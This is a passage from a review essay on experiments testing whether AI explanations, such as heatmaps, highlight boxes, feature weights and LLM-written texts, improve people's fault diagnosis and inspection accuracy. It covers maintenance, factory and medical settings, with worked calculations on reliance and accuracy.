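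The participants came from an online panel, not from a plant that was choosing a system, and they answered in April 2020. The paper's breakdown suggests that over 40% had less than two years' experience in industrial maintenance. The paper gives the final sample as 83 people in one passage and 120 in another.

A more basic problem is that accuracy and transparency are not really separate when a plant chooses a system. The participants could weigh accuracy as if they knew it, but a maintenance manager usually has only a supplier's figure, and the bearing studies described earlier show how misleading a figure of 99% can be. Even someone who cares only about accuracy could want a transparent model, to judge whether it will be accurate on a new machine.

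An earlier study, *The effect of transparency and trust on intelligent system acceptance* (Wanner, Herm and colleagues, 2022), suggests that this happens. In its survey of maintenance experts, expected performance appeared to drive acceptance. Transparency had an important indirect effect by influencing how much people trusted the system and how well they thought it performed. This fits the 2025 result but isn't fully independent support, since the two papers share three authors. Both also measured what people said they would prefer or accept, not what they did with a working system.

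How far a track record can replace an explanation also depends on how quickly a plant can build that record. Engineers in a chip factory can check a prediction by measuring the film. If they check 299 predictions and all are acceptable, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would have less than a 5% chance of making no errors in 299 predictions (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). A busy factory might collect that evidence in weeks.

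Machine faults are much rarer. To be equally confident that a detector has a recall above 90%, a plant would need to see it catch 29 real faults in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). At two serious faults a year, that would take more than 14 years. The calculation holds only if the machines and operating conditions stay the same, which is unlikely over such a period. Several plants could pool their results, but a detector that works well on one company's pumps may do worse on another's.

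A plant can learn much sooner how many alarms are false, because a crew can inspect the machine after each one. Parallel running would be most useful for measuring this, and an explanation could help the crew check individual alarms in the meantime. Missed faults remain a problem because a short trial may include no serious faults.

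## Experiments with practitioners and technicians: whether explanations improve diagnosis

It may take years for a plant to have enough serious faults to judge a detector. Researchers can get results sooner by giving people cases with known diagnoses, making some of the detector's advice wrong, and counting how many cases people diagnose correctly.

In a study published in October 2025, Zhao, Castelle and Turkay interviewed professionals during a simulated bearing diagnosis. Those with a lot of experience and knowledge understood the explanations but relied on them less. The explanations more easily misled those with experience but less knowledge. Researchers can learn from interviews how people use an explanation, but to find out whether it makes them more accurate, they also need a comparison group that gets the same advice without the explanation.

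### Heatmaps on circuit boards

The clearest result in favour of explanations comes from a factory, though it concerns images of products, not signals from machines. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested 48 workers at a Siemens electronics factory in Switzerland, with an average of 13.8 years' work experience. Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 images of printed circuit boards. Twenty-eight of the boards had a defect, such as a missing component.

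All the workers saw an AI's quality score for each board, from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless), and a picture of a faultless board for comparison. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap highlighting where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. Someone who approved everything would score 50%.

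| Measure | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Typical time per board | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | – |

The last two accuracy figures are weaker evidence that heatmaps expose an AI's mistakes than they appear, because the AI made so few. Its results correspond to two missed defects and three false alarms on 200 boards. The published percentages are consistent with 22 workers without heatmaps accepting 15 of 110 wrong verdicts, and 26 workers with heatmaps accepting 4 of 130.

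Most of the improvement came from workers accepting correct verdicts. The average worker overruled about 13 of the AI's 195 correct verdicts without heatmaps, and fewer than 3 with them. Heatmaps therefore prevented about ten of these mistakes per worker, but only about half a mistake per worker by helping people reject wrong verdicts. Telling workers that the AI was correct on 195 of the 200 boards might have produced some of the same gain, but no group in the experiment was told how accurate it was.

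Unlike a score, a heatmap also shows people where to look. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the test with people recruited online who had no expertise in the task, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, close to the workers' 7.7. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on knowing much about circuit boards. An arrow pointing to the suspicious component might have worked just as well, even if it revealed nothing about the AI's reasoning.

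### When the highlight is in the wrong place

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) tested what happens when an explanation points to the wrong place. In a simulated chocolate factory, participants checked images of chocolate moulds for faulty bars. A simulated AI always gave them its verdict, and in half of the experiment a box also marked the supposed fault.

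The researchers placed the boxes by hand to control how the system went wrong. Sometimes it missed a fault or reported one that didn't exist. In other cases it correctly reported a faulty mould, but the box marked an intact area.

The boxes made people faster. Boxes that marked the real fault also reduced errors, but boxes that marked an intact area when the fault was elsewhere increased them. Eye tracking suggested that errors increased because people spent less time searching the rest of the mould and so looked at the real fault less often. People differed a lot in how they responded to the boxes.

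The AI's verdict was correct in the cases with a misplaced box, so anyone who followed it would have answered correctly. Those who answered incorrectly presumably inspected the box, saw good chocolate and concluded that the AI was wrong. Relying too much on the explanation led them to reject a correct verdict.

A similar mistake could happen in a paper mill if a network correctly reports a damaged bearing but the attribution highlights an irrelevant frequency. An analyst who checks that frequency and finds nothing might dismiss the fault. The EXPLAIN guidebook warned that a poor explanation could lead operators to reject a good model, and the chocolate experiment gives some evidence that this can happen.

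Müller and colleagues built on about 30 years of research into visual cues. In mammography, marks on healthy tissue led readers to clear patients who had cancer elsewhere in the image. In another radiology experiment, a solid circle around a suspected tumour helped readers more than a dashed one when the mark was right, but made them more likely to miss tumours outside it. People also depend more on cues that are more reliable, which leads to mistakes on the rare occasions when a cue is wrong. Making a highlight more accurate or more noticeable can therefore make its remaining errors more dangerous.

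### How more reliance can lower accuracy

Suppose an aid classifies 100 machines as healthy or damaged, and engineers make the final decision. These invented figures describe three groups:

- Without an explanation, engineers follow 80% of the correct advice and 50% of the wrong advice.
- With a persuasive explanation, they follow 90% of the correct advice and 80% of the wrong advice.
- With an explanation they can check, they follow 90% of the correct advice and only 20% of the wrong advice.

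The table shows how many of their final decisions are correct.

| Aid is right about | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Checkable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 machines | 77 | 83 | 89 |
| 70 machines | 71 | 69 | 87 |
| 50 machines | 65 | 55 | 85 |

In general, if a is the share of advice that is right, F the share of right advice that people follow and O the share of wrong advice that they overrule:

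accuracy = aF + (1 − a)O

The persuasive explanation raises F by 0.1 and lowers O by 0.3, so it improves accuracy only when the aid is right more than 75% of the time. An experiment with a very accurate aid could easily make the explanation look helpful. The same explanation would lower accuracy in a plant where the aid was right less than 75% of the time, and engineers who liked the explanation might not notice.

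A milder version of this happened when Senoner and colleagues repeated their experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. With heatmaps, radiologists followed 82.1% of the AI's correct verdicts, up from 72.4%, but overruled only 50.8% of its wrong ones, down from 57.7%. Balanced accuracy still rose from 79.1% to 83.8%, partly because the AI was wrong about only 5 of the 50 images. At these rates, heatmaps would have reduced the number of correct answers only if the AI had been wrong more than about 58% of the time.

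In both groups, the radiologists found 90.4% of the images with lesions, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. The distinction also matters in condition monitoring, where an explanation that prevented ten needless inspections and caused one missed fault would improve accuracy but might leave the plant worse off.

### A maintenance aid with no measurable benefit from explanations

An experiment closer to condition monitoring found no significant effect. Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, tested 24 chemical-engineering students at the University of Toronto, ten of whom had worked in process operations. The students judged whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, had a minor malfunction or had failed.

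A decision aid gave its own answer for each case. The researchers compared four displays: the answer alone, the answer with a weight for each of five sensor readings, the answer with the IF-THEN rules behind it, and the answer with both weights and rules. Every student used each display for 12 cases. The aid was wrong in two of the 12 because it had used the wrong readings or given them the wrong weights.

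The type of display did not significantly affect how often students identified the right state, followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice. It also did not significantly change their trust, workload, confidence or speed. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues conclude that revealing an aid's reasons does not necessarily improve performance.

That conclusion is fair, but the experiment could easily have missed a large effect. Each display produced only 48 judgements of wrong advice, two from each student. For the display with weights, the published figures give an odds ratio of 1.43 for rejecting wrong advice, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 3.4. If students without explanations had rejected half of the wrong advice, that interval would correspond to rejection rates from 38% to 77% with explanations. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 90 such judgements in each group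 to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70%.

Some other results were close to the usual significance threshold. The display with weights had an odds ratio of 1.52 for identifying the right state, with a p-value of 0.06. For confidence, the paper gives a p-value of 0.66, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.06, so the published figure is probably a misprint. With so many measures, a few results this close to the threshold could still be due to chance.

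The task may also have left little room for explanations to help. The students had to be able to complete it with every display, so the researchers taught them a procedure for reaching a diagnosis without an explanation. Students read the five sensor values from graphs, compared each with a threshold, averaged the resulting probabilities for the three states and chose the most likely state. An analyst with dozens of alarms to check might not have time to diagnose each one fully, and could depend more on the explanation.

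The result is still useful evidence about interpretable models, because showing the rules produced no detectable improvement even though they were short and readable. Their main advantage could be something else, such as letting engineers correct the model, which the students had no chance to do.

### An AI aid that slowed people down

A diagnostic aid can also slow diagnosis. *Evaluating Technicians' Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance* (2024), from Pennsylvania State University, describes an experiment in which participants had to find and replace the four faulty parts in a simple nine-part electric circuit. The circuit imitated a sensor system on a computer-controlled machine tool.

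The 45 participants worked in three groups of 15. One group used a fault tree, which guides people through the possible causes in a logical order. Another used an AI aid that showed the probability that each part had failed, and the third had no aid. The table gives each group's averages.

| Measure | No aid | Fault tree | AI aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 390 s | 477 s | 563 s |
| Parts checked | 6.60 | 8.20 | 8.07 |
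| Good parts replaced | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Workload score | 7.06 | 6.44 | 8.56 |

People without an aid checked significantly fewer parts than the other groups. They also finished fastest, but in the comparison of all three groups, their lead in time was statistically significant only over the group with the AI aid. The differences in workload and in the number of good parts replaced could easily be due to chance.

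These results say little about real AI diagnosis, because the researchers assigned the probabilities themselves. They arranged them so that anyone who followed the aid would need eight checks. Checking parts in random order would also take eight on average. With k faulty parts among n, the expected number of checks needed to find them all is:

k(n + 1)/(k + 1) = 4 × 10/5 = 8

The AI aid was therefore no better than checking in random order, and reading it took extra time. People without an aid did better than random, perhaps because they started with likely causes such as the battery. A model trained on real repair records might have saved several checks.

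The unaided group needed the fewest checks, although the researchers suggest that such systems could improve productivity by reducing the number of checks. They also estimate that showing only two options at a time would save 8.4 seconds and reduce mental load by 15%, based on a model of how people use an interface rather than a test with people.

The experiment doesn't show whether technicians would respond in the same way, because the 30 people in the groups with an aid were students with no relevant experience. The researchers also recruited the unaided group later, and they didn't test whether either aid worked better with an explanation. The experiment does show why studies of explanations need an unaided group. If the researchers had compared only the two aids, the fault tree would have looked like a success, even though people finished sooner without help.

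### Experience and knowledge

The bearing study by Zhao, Castelle and Turkay separates experience from knowledge, a distinction that could matter when engineers judge a model's explanation. For the laboratory bearing described earlier, outer-ring damage should produce a peak at 107.4 Hz. Suppose a network reports outer-ring damage and its explanation highlights a peak at 119.8 Hz. An engineer who has replaced hundreds of bearings, and knows that damaged ones produce peaks, might accept the explanation. Someone who can calculate the expected frequency would see that the peak is in the wrong place and is exactly four times the shaft speed, so it may have nothing to do with the outer ring.

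Years in a job are an imperfect measure of this kind of knowledge. TU Dresden's *Comparison of projects on industrial fault diagnosis* describes the university's attempt to measure it more directly. In a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, researchers asked technicians and apprentices to draw maps of how a car or packaging machine works, then tested whether those who drew better maps also formed better hypotheses and diagnosed faults more successfully. Experiments on explanations could use a similar test to separate participants who understand the machine from those who have only worked with it for a long time.

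In other fields, the effect of cues has depended on people's skill or experience. Müller and colleagues cite research in which visual cues helped less able mammogram readers but made the most able ones worse. At airport security, cues helped inexperienced screeners most. People who do poorly alone have more to gain from help, and an expert's own judgement may be better than the cue.

Novices may also find it harder to notice bad advice. In medicine, *Can Less Be More?* (de Vries, Franke and Schrills) compared 11 doctors with 10 medical students diagnosing broken forearms in children. One system recommended a diagnosis and treatment and defended its choice, while the other gave feedback on the user's own ideas. The advice was wrong in 3 of the 12 cases. The paper suggests that only novices relied too much on the feedback system, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.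 It also cites a systematic review which found that both experts and novices rely too much on automated advice, and that novices do so more. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the benefits and risks of explanations also varied with expertise in a skin disease study led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

These experiments do not establish who would benefit most in a plant. A less experienced analyst might gain more from a correct explanation and lose more from a wrong one, so the overall effect would depend on how often the model and its explanations are wrong.

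### Explanations that increase trust without testing it

People may feel that they understand a model without being able to tell when it is wrong. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) studied this feeling in 128 people recruited online. They saw seven kinds of plot that explained a model's predictions, including SHAP and LIME plots and the circuit-board heatmap from the Siemens experiment. They rated each plot once by itself and once with an explanation of how to read it, written by the large language model GPT-5.6 Sol.

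On a five-point scale, the text raised agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96. Trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention checks, but the gains among them were similar.

The study did not test whether people understood the models better, made better decisions or trusted the right predictions. If a text raises trust equally for correct and incorrect predictions, it works like the persuasive explanation in the invented example. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a plausible text could create an illusion of understanding. For high-stakes uses, they recommend also testing whether people can spot errors and whether they rely on the model appropriately.

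One of the texts shows how easily an explanation can turn into persuasion. The language model's text about the circuit board correctly directed readers to a highlighted connector, but it also included the claim that heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. The researchers had instructed the model to include such improvements. The figure is accurate, but it isn't evidence that the AI was right about the board in the picture. This scenario had one of the largest increases in trust, though the study can't show how much the accuracy claim contributed.

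Rajabiyazdi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people performed worst when they received any kind of explanation, yet said they understood the system better. A plant that judged explanations only by a staff survey could therefore choose one that made diagnosis worse.

### Why the results differ

Some tasks suit explanations better than others. When inspecting a circuit board, finding the right place is almost enough, because a worker who sees an empty space where a component should be can reject the board. An analyst who finds the right peak in a spectrum often still has to decide what caused it, how severe the damage is and whether the machine can keep running.

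An explanation is also more useful when checking it takes less work than diagnosing the fault from scratch. The Siemens workers could compare one highlighted component with the same component on a faultless board, while the Toronto students had to look up five readings and repeat most of the calculation. Checking a highlighted peak in an envelope spectrum is more like the Siemens task, because an analyst can compare the peak with a single calculated frequency. Analysts have no similarly quick way to check attribution scores for thousands of raw vibration readings.

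The number of wrong verdicts and the kind of mistake also matter. At Siemens, 26 of the AI's 29 alarms were correct, so workers gained a lot by learning to accept them. In the Swedish paper mills, analysts consider under 20% of alarms informative. An explanation there would need to help people reject alarms quickly without dismissing the real ones, and the Siemens experiment had only three false alarms to test this. The chocolate experiment also included cases where the verdict was right but the explanation was wrong, a kind of error that most of the other studies did not isolate.

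Expertise matters because people can only check an explanation against something they know or can look up. The reference picture gave even inexperienced people a way to check the heatmap. A plant could similarly help less experienced analysts by showing the calculated fault frequencies next to the highlighted peak, along with a spectrum from a healthy bearing. This seems worth testing, but it would not help with faults that have no recognisable peak.

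### How many such experiments there are

Few experiments have tested whether explanations help maintenance staff diagnose machine faults. *Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) reviewed 63 journal articles, published from 2019 to early 2025, on explainable systems that keep a person involved in maintenance decisions. The count includes articles on the subject whether or not they report experiments with maintenance staff. The review found a lack of empirical research on whether generative AI makes such systems easier to use, understand and trust. Truss and colleagues have since added evidence on perceived understanding and trust, but not from maintenance workers.

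Müller and colleagues, who ran the machine-tool experiment, found no earlier publication on how technicians interact with diagnostic systems when repairing a fault. They also note that most evaluations of explainable AI with human participants had relied only on subjective ratings and used general images, such as cats and dogs, instead of realistic work.

In a more informative experiment, vibration analysts would diagnose faults from real recordings of machines that a crew later opened and inspected. The experiment would compare analysts working alone, with a model's verdict, and with both a verdict and an explanation. Some verdicts would be wrong, and some explanations would highlight the wrong part of the recording. If the proportion of healthy machines were realistic, the experiment would also show whether explanations reduce the time analysts lose to false alarms. It would need many cases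 of wrong advice, and because experts are few and busy, several plants might have to take part.

Researchers could also test explanations of the machine instead of the model. In a project that runs from 2024 to 2027, TU Dresden is studying diagrams of cause and effect in food-processing and packaging lines. The project compares simple causal chains, which may be easier to follow, with fuller process models, which are more realistic but could overwhelm operators. Such diagrams might suit the copper-mine and pulp-mill operators who mistook feature importance for cause.
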